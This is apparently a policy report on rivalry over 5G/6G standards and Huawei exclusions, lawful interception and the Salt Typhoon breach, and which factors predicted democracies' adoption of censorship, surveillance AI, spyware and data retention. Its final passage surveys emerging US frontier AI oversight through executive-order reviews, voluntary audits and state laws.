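A common standard gave the rivals new things to compete over. A standard-essential patent covers something that every compliant phone has to do, so its owner can collect royalties from every manufacturer but has to offer reasonable terms. In 2021 Huawei, the world's largest maker of network equipment, said it would charge up to $2.50 for each 5G phone. Phones used in countries that ban Huawei's base stations still rely on its patents.

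These royalties make each technical choice valuable. In 2016 3GPP had to choose codes that let a receiver correct errors in a 5G signal. Huawei backed polar codes, while Qualcomm and Samsung backed an older type called LDPC. Delegates chose polar codes for the control signals and LDPC for the much larger flow of data. The compromise resembles the merged standard in the game, since both sides had patents in the result. In 2018 critics in China accused the Chinese manufacturer Lenovo of having voted for the American side in an early round of the 3GPP vote, and its founder had to defend the company's patriotism.

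Governments now treat patent totals as a measure of national strength. Guancha's *美国拉24国搞6G“小圈子”抱团围堵，中国手握这张牌* (2026) cites a Chinese report that credits China with 40.3% of the world's 6G patent applications. The figure shows how much effort Chinese firms are making, but not how much they will earn, because nobody can know which patents 6G will require until 3GPP has written the standard.

### Which democracies excluded Huawei?

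The sharpest conflict has been over who supplies the equipment. A base station's manufacturer maintains the software for years and could, in principle, use an update to spy on traffic or shut a network down. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. Huawei denies that it would help them in this way, and no government has published proof that it has. Britain, which inspected Huawei's software for years, reported bad engineering in 2019 but did not blame the Chinese state for the defects.

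Democracies have reached very different decisions on the same evidence.

| Democracy | Decision |
|---|---|
| Australia | Excluded Huawei from 5G in August 2018, the first country to do so |
| United States | Restricted its access to American technology in 2019 and stopped approving its new equipment in 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Ordered its removal from 5G by the end of 2027 |
| Sweden | Banned it from 5G in October 2020, with removal by January 2025 |
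| Canada | Announced a ban on its 4G and 5G equipment in May 2022 |
| Germany | Agreed with operators in 2024 on removal from the 5G core by the end of 2026 |
| India | No formal ban, but operators may buy only from approved "trusted" sources |
| South Korea | No ban; one of the three main operators uses Huawei |
| Spain, Austria | No general ban; operators still use Chinese equipment |

Close American allies were the first to restrict Huawei, though not always willingly. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the outer parts of its networks. It reversed that decision in July, after new American sanctions cut Huawei off from the chips it depended on and British officials could no longer vouch for its products. China has restricted foreign suppliers too, and Ericsson and Nokia's combined share of its mobile networks fell from about 12% in 2020 to 4% in 2024.

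The European Union is now trying to set common rules. In January 2026, the Commission proposed giving operators 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers from key parts of mobile networks, starting when a list of those suppliers is published, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo para que las* (2026) reported that the European Parliament wanted to cut this to two years and Spain wanted to extend it to four.

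Operators object to the cost of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. GSMA Intelligence estimated it at up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure (Huang, 2026, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*). The Austrian operator Drei expected a large-scale replacement to cost it several hundred million euros (Xinhua, 2026, *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move*). Both estimates come from the industry that would have to pay. GSMA Intelligence belongs to the industry's trade association, and Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency. But operators face real adjustment costs, which help explain why countries with a lot of Chinese equipment have been slow to act.

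EU governments have also weakened the proposal by dropping a plan to designate whole countries as cyber risks, because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*). They kept the power to ban individual companies.

### Where 6G stands

3GPP agreed a timetable for 6G in June 2026. The final specifications are due in March 2029, but IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21 which will specify 6G RAN, Core* (2026) reports that delegates postponed a decision on how operators will move from 5G to 6G. States will also negotiate over frequencies at an ITU conference in Shanghai in late 2027. The rivals already allocate the 6 GHz band differently. The United States opened all of it to Wi-Fi in 2020, while China set aside the upper part for mobile networks in 2023. *6G standards face fragmentation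 risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says* (Tomás, 2026) reports an analyst's warning that disputes over frequencies and network architecture could split the standard.

The United States has meanwhile organised its allies. Ten governments endorsed joint principles in February 2024 (NTIA, 2024, *Joint Statement Endorsing Principles for 6G*). In July 2026, 25 backed a plan of work for "like-minded nations" to shape the future of wireless communications (NTIA, 2026, *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security*). Officials hope the plan will curb Chinese influence, after Chinese firms gained market share abroad in 5G equipment (Neenan, 2026, *US Officials Want Allied Control Over 6G*).

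The plan's signatories intend to work through the existing standards bodies, where each remains free to take its own position, rather than propose a separate standard. Chinese industry also wants a single worldwide standard written in the ITU and 3GPP, according to Xinhua's *财经聚焦｜标准研制加速冲刺，6G还有多远* (2026). Both camps have commercial reasons for this, since Chinese manufacturers want to keep selling abroad and American and European patent owners want royalties from phones sold in China.

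### Wiretaps in the specifications

Mobile standards also spread a control tool, lawful interception, around the world. Lawful interception is access to communications that the law requires network operators to build in for the authorities. Police had tapped calls for decades, but digital exchanges and mobile phones made this harder. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of October 1994 therefore required phone companies to design networks that could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to investigators. Regulators extended the act to broadband and many internet calls in 2005.

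After talks between European and American officials, EU governments adopted a similar list of police requirements for interception in January 1995, but they did not publish it until late 1996. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned such requirements into technical specifications. These describe three links between an operator and an agency, which carry the request, data about the call (such as numbers and times), and the conversation. 3GPP also wrote interception into its specifications, so manufacturers build it into equipment they sell to both democracies and autocracies.

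Russia's version, SORM, dates from the mid-1990s. Operators have to install equipment that connects their networks to a control panel at the FSB, the security service. An officer can start a tap from that panel without asking the company.

| | United States | ETSI specifications | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the tap? | An employee of the phone company | Usually the operator, but national law decides | An FSB officer |
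| Who must authorise it? | Generally a judge | Whoever national law names | A judge |
| Does the operator see the order? | Yes | Usually, through the first link | No |

Russian law requires a court order for interception, just as American law generally does. But an American phone company has to see a court order or other legal authority before one of its employees enables the interception. That employee doesn't work for the agency and can refuse an invalid request or notice that there are too many. The FSB can intercept communications directly, without showing its order to anyone at the operator. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this direct access made the system particularly prone to abuse.

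Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan built systems on the Russian model. Direct access may also exist elsewhere, since Vodafone disclosed in 2014 that authorities in a few of the countries where it operated could connect directly to its network. It didn't name the countries because doing so would have been illegal in some of them.

Interception equipment also spread from democracies to autocracies. In 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish and German joint venture, supplied Iran's phone company with a centre for monitoring calls, which it defended as standard lawful interception technology. Interception technology converged because engineers could standardise the links between operators and the police. Safeguards such as review by an independent judge stayed national, since technical specifications couldn't provide them.

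### Salt Typhoon

Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, carried out the 2024 breach of American phone companies that engineers cite in the encryption dispute. They breached several companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement. The White House counted nine affected companies by the end of the year. In August 2025 the FBI said the hackers had hit at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries.

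A list of wiretap targets is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can show which of its agents the FBI has found. The intrusion is therefore strong evidence that interception systems attract capable attackers, but weaker evidence that those systems let the attackers in. Investigators traced much of the campaign to known router flaws and stolen passwords, and the hackers could still have taken call records if there had been no wiretap system.

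An older case in Greece shows the specific danger more clearly, because the intruders used the interception feature itself. In 2004 and 2005, they secretly switched on the interception functions in the Ericsson exchanges of Vodafone's Greek network and tapped about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone hadn't installed the software that would have managed and logged legal taps, so it noticed nothing for months.

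Salt Typhoon also exposed a limit of the Huawei bans. AT&T and Verizon had not built their networks with Huawei's equipment, and Chinese hackers got in anyway. Excluding a supplier closes one route into a network, but badly maintained routers from a trusted supplier leave others open. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 Act obliges phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. The commission withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership.

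### Did a common standard bring political agreement?

3GPP completed the 5G standard in June 2018, and Australia excluded Huawei two months later. Technical agreement didn't settle the political dispute, and it may have made exclusion easier. In the coordination game, a state had to give up the common standard to get its bonus for independence. In practice, a state gets most of the security bonus by choosing who makes the equipment and maintains its software. An Australian operator can buy from Ericsson and still use the same standard, phones and roaming agreements as an operator in China. Replacing a supplier is expensive, but much cheaper than leaving the standard.

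Rivalry pushed Washington to keep working with Huawei on standards while it tried to drive the company out of networks. After the Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could legally discuss technical details with Huawei's staff in standards meetings. Some American firms held back, which risked leaving Huawei with more influence. In June 2020 the department changed its rules so that American firms could take part.

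The convergence hypothesis fits telecom's technical standards, though network effects were the main cause and the allies took two generations to agree on common ones. Rival governments also adopted similar policies of excluding foreign suppliers, but these made their markets more separate. The United States and Russia shared a technical design for interception but remained as far apart as before on who can check the security services.

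This arrangement depends on governments trusting the standard even when they distrust the supplier. Guancha reported that in March 2026 Arielle Roth, who heads the American agency behind the 6G plan, warned against repeating an old model built on censorship, surveillance and control. If governments came to believe that the specifications themselves reflected such a model, changing suppliers would no longer be enough, and a separate standard would become more attractive.

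## What predicted whether democracies adopted authoritarian control tools?

Democracies have differed in their use of authoritarian control tools, although any of them can buy the same interception equipment as an autocracy and could order internet providers to block a newspaper. Germany repealed a blocking law while France kept one, and India has shut down networks hundreds of times while most democracies never have. Flonk's *Social Unrest or Political Constraints?* sorts the possible reasons for governments' removal requests into demand for control, which unrest can raise, and constraints such as the rule of law. Foreign suppliers, private companies and rival states may also influence whether governments adopt these tools.

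A government adopts a control tool when it buys the tool or passes a law to use it. It abuses the tool when it uses it against critics or political opponents, or goes beyond what its own law allows. Suppose terrorism leads ten democracies to buy software for hacking phones, and the two with the weakest courts use it on the opposition. Researchers could correctly blame either terrorism or weak courts, depending on whether they counted purchases or victims.

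### Terrorist attacks

*Terrorism Civil Liberties and Political Rights* (Hunter, 2016) found that terrorism weakened civil liberties and political rights in 48 democracies between 1971 and 2007, and that the effect was stronger in some types of democracy than in others. Most of that period predates widespread internet use. *Terrorism and internet censorship* (Meserve and Pemstein, 2020) tested whether democracies also respond to attacks by increasing internet censorship.

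Meserve and Pemstein first needed a measure of censorship. Because nobody can observe censorship in full, they treated it as a latent variable, which researchers infer from several imperfect signs. They built their measure from the transparency reports in which internet firms disclose the removal requests they receive from governments. Many requests to one firm may reflect a quirk of that firm, but if several firms receive many requests from the same government, that government is probably censoring a lot. The researchers also compared their measure with a second indicator based on surveys of experts.

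Increases in terrorism predicted surges in censorship in democracies on both measures. The panel study followed the same countries over several years, so it could relate changes in attacks to changes in censorship. Using two measures matters because they have different faults. Companies record only the requests they receive, and experts may assume a government has become more repressive because they have read about its response to an attack.

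Meserve and Pemstein then looked at France, where deaths from terrorism had risen sharply. They compared it with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other countries that resembled France before the attacks. Suppose a blend of 60% of country X and 40% of country Y had matched France's censorship score for years. If X scores 10 and Y scores 20 after the attacks, the blend scores 14. If France scores 30, the gap of 16 is an estimate of the attacks' effect. In the real comparison, French censorship rose after several large attacks.

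The attacks better explain how forcefully France used its powers than why it had them. Parliament gave officials the power to block terrorist websites in November 2014, two months before gunmen killed 17 people in and around Paris, including staff of the magazine Charlie Hebdo. But other powers came later. Flonk cites the Intelligence Act of 2015, which let French agencies hack computers to gather information.

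Terrorism played a much smaller role in Flonk's own statistical model of removal requests to Google. The number of terrorist incidents had almost no relationship with whether a government asked Google to remove security-related content, or with how much it wanted removed. The two results may be compatible, because Flonk mainly compared countries, while the French study followed one country through a shock. A state with frequent attacks may have settled into a routine, whereas a sudden massacre puts a government under pressure to do something new. Neither study tests that explanation directly.

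### Who asks Google to remove criticism?

Flonk's model provides more evidence about institutions. Google's staff assign a reason to each government request, and the records Flonk used included 27,640 items classified under government criticism and 212,511 under national security. Most governments made no requests in either category in most years between 2011 and 2017. Flonk therefore estimated separately whether a government made any request and, if so, how many items it listed.

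For the second step, the table shows how many items each type of regime asked Google to remove for every item a liberal democracy did, after adjusting for wealth, population, terrorism and several other factors. An electoral democracy holds free elections but has weaker checks on its government than a liberal democracy. An electoral autocracy holds elections that the opposition can't realistically win.

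| Regime | Criticism of the government | National security |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 1 | 1 |
| Electoral democracy | 9.8 | 0.27 (no clear difference) |
| Electoral autocracy | 26 | 0.29 (no clear difference) |
| Closed autocracy | 151 | 0.03 (weak evidence) |

The exact multiples for criticism are very uncertain because only 101 of the 890 observations include any such request. For closed autocracies, the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 1,650. But even a multiple of 14 is a large difference, and the regimes fall in the order one would expect if institutions restrained governments.

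In the first step, regime type made no clear difference to whether a government ever asked for criticism to be removed. Germany, Denmark, Canada and Japan all did so at least once. Requests from local officials or the police count as state requests, so these cases don't necessarily reflect national policy. Institutions seem to have done much more to limit the scale of political removals than to prevent the first one.

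The security column is less informative about autocracies, since China already blocks most of Google's services. Governments with a greater capacity to filter the internet asked Google to remove more security content, and so did those that monitored social media more. Flonk had expected governments with other means of control to rely less on Google. The result fits the critics' fear that adopting one tool leads governments to adopt others, although a government that wants more control may acquire all of them anyway.

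### Do elections restrain censorship?

If voters punish censorship, democratic governments should be most careful just before an election. *Democracy and Internet Control* (Meher and Zhang, 2023) explains why. Suppose half of all politicians are biased towards censorship and always remove contested content, while the other half remove it only when it is harmful, which is half the time. In 100 cases split evenly between the two groups, biased politicians make 50 removals and unbiased ones make 25. A voter who sees a removal therefore concludes that the incumbent has a one in three chance of being unbiased. A challenger picked at random has a one in two chance, so the voter prefers the challenger. This gives an incumbent who wants another term a reason to leave removals to somebody else, even when the content is harmful.

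Meher and Zhang tested this on Google's transparency reports. In their main model, government requests rise by about 1,460 from the beginning to the end of a leader's term in an autocracy. In a democracy the change is about -22, which is practically zero. They describe this as a fall in democracies, but requests fall only relative to autocracies. Much of the increase among autocracies may also come from Russia, which asked Google to remove 182,462 items in the first half of 2018, when it held a presidential election.

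Court orders showed no pattern around elections in either kind of regime. Meher and Zhang treat these orders as a sign that politicians have delegated the decision to users, but the inference is weak because judges aren't users. Their evidence is consistent with elections restraining democratic governments, but also with those governments hardly thinking about elections when they send requests.

### The trade in surveillance AI

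Removal requests cost a government almost nothing, but a facial recognition camera network is a major purchase, often from abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected the most comprehensive data on this trade in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They began with the bibliography of a 2019 report on AI surveillance, which yielded 313 confirmed deals. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in that report, and of 2,878 surveillance AI firms listed in a financial database. Software picked out deals, which research assistants then checked.

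The result was 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Beraja and colleagues used the 100 largest economies for their analysis. Among these, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

Chinese exports look like an obvious route by which authoritarian tools might reach democracies. But strong democracies bought most of their surveillance AI elsewhere.

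| Average deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies thus averaged more than twice as many deals as the other group. Beraja and colleagues still conclude that weak democracies and autocracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, because they measure those imports relative to a country's other purchases. Strong democracies tend to be richer and import more advanced technology of every kind, so they can sign more surveillance AI deals even if those deals make up a smaller share of what they buy.

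The researchers estimated how likely one country was to sell another a given technology, allowing for the size of both economies and the distance between them. For frontier technologies other than surveillance AI, such as robots and genomic products, weak democracies and autocracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to be buyers. For surveillance AI, they were still less likely to be buyers, but by only half a percentage point.

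China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy, compared with its exports of other frontier technologies. American exports showed no such tilt. Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern, and neither did American companies' refusal to sell to some governments. Only three of the 23 American firms had announced such a policy, and the Chinese tilt was already visible before the first announcement.

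### What unrest did

Weak democracies and autocracies bought more surveillance AI from China when their citizens were protesting. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, such a country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to sign at least one Chinese surveillance AI deal, depending on the control variables. Purchases didn't rise in the years before the unrest. Unrest also didn't predict imports of surveillance AI from the United States or of other advanced technology from China.

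Strong democracies showed no such response. This is the best evidence that domestic unrest leads to different choices under different institutions, though the measure of unrest is broad. The measure comes from a database of news stories and includes threats, demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

Mature democracies can also be tempted to use authoritarian control tools. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) notes that after riots in France in 2023, President Emmanuel Macron and the EU commissioner Thierry Breton both raised the idea of shutting down social media platforms during civil unrest. France didn't do so on the mainland, but it blocked TikTok in New Caledonia the following year.

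Beraja and colleagues also measured election quality, using an index that covers media bias, violence, the presence of monitors and whether the opposition can run without harassment. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, election quality declined between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. The researchers found no such decline among 45 mature democracies.

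The buyer's aims seem to have mattered more than the seller's nationality. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government trying to tighten its control may both buy surveillance systems and tilt elections, without either causing the other. They don't claim that Chinese cameras undermine weak democracies. Two of their other findings support this explanation. Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more Chinese arms during unrest, and electoral quality declined by about as much where they had bought surveillance AI from the United States, although that estimate is less certain.

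The paper also reports a comparison based on very few countries. Of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that imported the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported the least.

The data are also limited as evidence about democracies because they come from public announcements, which leave out secret purchases, and cover ordinary security as well as political control. One deal equipped a bridge between Hong Kong and Macao, and another helped Brazil's police seize drug smugglers' assets. The absence of electoral erosion is reassuring about only one kind of abuse, since an index of electoral quality wouldn't reflect a mature democracy's use of facial recognition on a minority or on journalists if its elections stayed fair.

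### Spyware and the supply of a secret tool

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments for breaking into phones. It can read messages before the phone encrypts them, so it gives the police back much of the access they lost when end-to-end encryption spread. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, which needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry for each export.

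Spyware is a good test of whether supply mattered because few governments could build anything comparable themselves. In 2023 the political scientists Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot counted 74 governments that had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from seized phones since 2011. They classed 44 as autocracies and 30 as democracies. Firms based in Israel or connected to it had supplied 56 of the 74. Democracies could buy these tools and learn to use them without help from an autocracy.

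NSO told a committee of the European Parliament in 2022 that it had sold Pegasus to 14 EU member states. They used it in very different ways. German federal police bought a version with some functions switched off to comply with German law, according to press reports. Poland's government paid for Pegasus from a fund for crime victims. Its targets included Krzysztof Brejza, whose phone was infected in 2019 while he ran the main opposition party's election campaign. In 2024, after a change of government, Poland's prosecutor general counted 578 people, some of them ordinary criminal suspects, whom the authorities had targeted with Pegasus between 2017 and 2022.

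Poland fits the theory that weak institutions lead to abuse, because its government had spent those years bringing the courts and prosecutors under political control. Spain fits it less well. In 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified at least 65 people connected with Catalonia's independence movement whose phones had been targeted or infected with spyware. Spain's intelligence chief told a parliamentary committee that a judge had approved the surveillance of 18 of them. No one has publicly accounted for the rest. The government dismissed the intelligence chief that May.

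Governments can also restrict the supply of these tools. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, even though the FBI had bought Pegasus to test it. Later that month, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the list of countries to which its firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37. The shorter list left out Poland and Hungary but included most other EU members. Restricting exports this way can keep spyware from governments with a poor record, but not from a government like Spain's, which stayed on the list.

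### Companies that say yes

According to Flonk, democracies rely heavily on private companies to remove content because they have fewer alternatives. Democratic governments can't easily shut down a network or hire large numbers of trolls, but platforms can delete even lawful posts under their own terms of service.

Companies don't always comply with government requests. In the data Meher and Zhang used, Twitter complied with 38.7% of requests from democracies and 38.5% of those from autocracies. The similarity suggests that Twitter didn't simply defer to democratic governments, though the two groups may have asked for different things. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, describes how governments improve their chances by offering tax cuts or help with expansion, threatening a company's access to the market, and cultivating or intimidating its local staff.

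Indonesia, a democracy, shows how hard it can be to separate adopting a control tool from abusing it. Global Press Journal's *Harmful Content Hard Truths* reports that Indonesia's communications ministry asked platforms to remove 186,496 pieces of "negative content" in the first half of 2025, and that platforms processed 76.3% of the requests, by the government's figures. Most governments would want some of that content removed. But the ministry also used X's rules on harmful material against posts about the mass rapes of 1998, which an Indonesian official denies took place.

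Companies' willingness to cooperate probably affects which tool a democracy uses more than whether it uses one. Britain needed no blocking law because BT agreed to filter child abuse images, while Germany passed NetzDG after platforms refused to act on hate speech. The evidence on this may get worse, because most research on removal requests depends on voluntary transparency reports from major platforms, and *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) notes a steep decline in new ones since 2021.

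### The data retention ruling

In 2014, courts had their clearest chance to remove a control tool from a whole group of democracies. After bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in March 2006. It required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The records covered every customer, whether or not the police suspected them of anything, but didn't have to include the content of calls or messages.

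The EU's highest court struck the directive down on 8 April 2014, in a case brought by campaigners in Ireland and Austria. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically the entire population, didn't require a court or independent body to approve access to the records, and didn't make companies store them inside the EU.

The decision ended the EU-wide obligation but not retention itself, because each member state had its own law. Some national courts struck down their countries' laws. Britain, then a member, rushed an emergency act through Parliament that July to keep its system going. In December 2016 the EU court ruled that national laws, too, couldn't require general retention to fight crime.

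Several governments persisted, and in October 2020 the court created an exception. It allowed a state to order general retention for a limited period when it faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. In April 2021, France's highest administrative court used this exception to preserve much of the French system, provided the government regularly reviewed whether the threat continued, and a measure that judges had allowed for emergencies became close to routine. In 2025 the European Commission began consulting on a new EU retention law.

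The courts acted too late to prevent the adoption of this control tool, since the directive had been in force for eight years before the ruling. But they did make governments narrow their laws, justify them by a specific threat and defend them again in court. Russia's courts, by contrast, have left in place a much more intrusive 2016 law that makes companies store the content of messages for up to six months and records about them for up to three years.

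Courts can do this only with tools they know about. The Irish and Austrian campaigners could read the directive, but the people Poland hacked found out from researchers who examined their phones.

### Tools aimed at a rival

Rivalry with an autocracy played little part in the cases so far, but it is the stated reason for the American law on TikTok, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024. The law concerns apps controlled by a "foreign adversary", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok could face fines of up to $5,000 per user.

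Supporters argued that China could use the app to collect data on some 170 million Americans and to secretly shape what they watched. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, relying on the argument about data collection. It therefore didn't have to decide whether a government may ban a platform out of fear of its content.

The American law had safeguards that India's TikTok ban lacked. Congress debated it in public, and ByteDance could challenge it before it took effect, while India's government acted by executive order and heard the companies afterwards. But these safeguards did not stop President Trump from telling officials not to enforce the law and repeatedly extending the deadline, although Congress had provided for only one extension of up to 90 days. In January 2026 ByteDance handed the American business to a joint venture in which it kept 19.9%,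 just under the 20% at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled. For a year, a company that decides what millions of voters see had depended on one politician's goodwill to keep its platform running.

Rivalry with China isn't enough to produce a nationwide TikTok ban, because most of China's rivals haven't imposed one. Taiwan has more to fear from Beijing than the United States does, yet it bars TikTok only from government devices, as do Japan and Australia. In December 2025 Taiwan blocked another Chinese app, Xiaohongshu, for a year, but it cited fraud. Countries can also ban TikTok without being rivals of China. Albania blocked it in March 2025 after a teenager died in a stabbing that followed an argument online.

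Investment screening, which lets a government examine foreign purchases of companies and block them on security grounds, spread much more widely. It governs who owns a firm rather than what people can say, so it isn't strictly a control tool, but it has the same justification as the TikTok law and can apply to the same companies. The United States widened its system in 2018 to cover minority stakes in firms that hold sensitive personal data, and the following year it pressed a Chinese company to sell the dating app Grindr. Roughly half of the EU's members screened investments when the EU adopted common rules in 2019, and 24 of the 27 did by 2024. China set up a broader system of its own in January 2021.

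Even the safeguards in this field are fairly similar. Chinese law makes the outcome of a security review final. American courts can't review a president's decision to block a deal either, though a 2014 ruling requires the government to show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Firms in both countries have few rights to challenge a security finding, and a democracy accepts this more easily when the firm is foreign.

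Rivalry therefore predicts that democracies will adopt tools that target the rival's companies, such as the exclusion of Huawei from 5G. There is little evidence that rivalry led democracies to monitor or censor their own citizens more. The risk is that governments later use powers created for foreign firms domestically. The TikTok law limits this risk by naming four countries, and adding another would require a new law or an amendment to the definition.

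### Weighing the predictors

None of this evidence comes from an experiment, and several predictors tend to occur together. Weak democracies are often poorer, have courts that are less independent, and buy more from China, so it is hard to say how much each factor matters alone. In the table, "strong" means that different kinds of evidence agree, "moderate" means that one good comparison or several cases point the same way, and "weak" means that the evidence is thin or conflicting.

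| Predictor | Main evidence | Adoption | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | Meserve and Pemstein on censorship; the Data Retention Directive; against them, Flonk's near-zero estimate | Moderate | Weak |
| Domestic unrest | Beraja and colleagues on Chinese surveillance AI; India's shutdowns | Moderate in weak democracies, weak in mature ones | Moderate in weak democracies |
| Weak institutions | Flonk on removing criticism; Pegasus in Poland | Weak | Strong |
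| Approaching elections | Meher and Zhang on removal requests | Weak | Weak |
| Foreign supply | Pegasus; the surveillance AI trade | Moderate, mainly for tools a state can't build | Weak |
| Willing companies | Cleanfeed; removals in Indonesia | Moderate, mainly for the choice of tool | Weak |
| Lack of court control | The data retention rulings; Pegasus in Spain | Weak | Moderate |
| Rivalry with an autocracy | The TikTok law; investment screening; Huawei | Strong for tools aimed at the rival's firms, weak for others | Weak |

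## Are frontier AI oversight regimes converging now?

The US government restricted a rival's companies when it acted against TikTok and Huawei, but with frontier AI it has to regulate its own. American firms make most of the leading models, and the government wants them to stay ahead of China's. The Chinese government faces the same conflict with Chinese developers. The EU has few frontier developers and mostly regulates foreign ones, so strict rules burden its own industry less.

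The EU, the US and China all want to prevent the most capable models from causing serious harm, and they all want their economies to use AI widely. But their rules depend on different criteria, so a model can fall under one regime and not the other two. The EU's main duties begin when a developer uses a certain amount of computing power. The US review depends on how good a model is at hacking, and China's review depends on whether a service can influence public opinion.

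### Washington's voluntary review

Federal policy has reversed twice in three years. President Biden's order of October 2023 told agencies to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order on reviewing new models. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Trump had recently backed away from an earlier proposal, which was inspired partly by Mythos, a model that Anthropic developed and said was too dangerous to release to the public.

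*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text in the Federal Register, tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and a developer can ask for that decision during development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. A company that plans to release a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September, and might release it to the public after 1 October or never.

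Officials can't stop the release. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed a much longer review, of up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

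Agencies had 60 days to design the framework for these reviews. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was ready but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The tests and thresholds are classified. The White House did not publish the framework itself, though it is unclassified and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

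This secrecy favours large companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small developer can't easily decide whether to volunteer for a review when it doesn't know the terms.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. That month the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, reached an agreement with the government after suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement. There was no public sign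 of a change by early December.

### An accord on auditors

In the autumn, the White House turned from government testing to private audits. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised independent audits and internal controls to keep models from breaking into computer systems. The signing followed a breach of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, which also led to a class action against OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism in the accord and noted that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

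The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Days later, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance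 by the same date.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the audits will be of little use unless auditors can examine internal systems and report problems without losing their contracts.

### Three state laws and the attempts to override them

The binding American rules come from the states. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours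 and creates an office to oversee developers.

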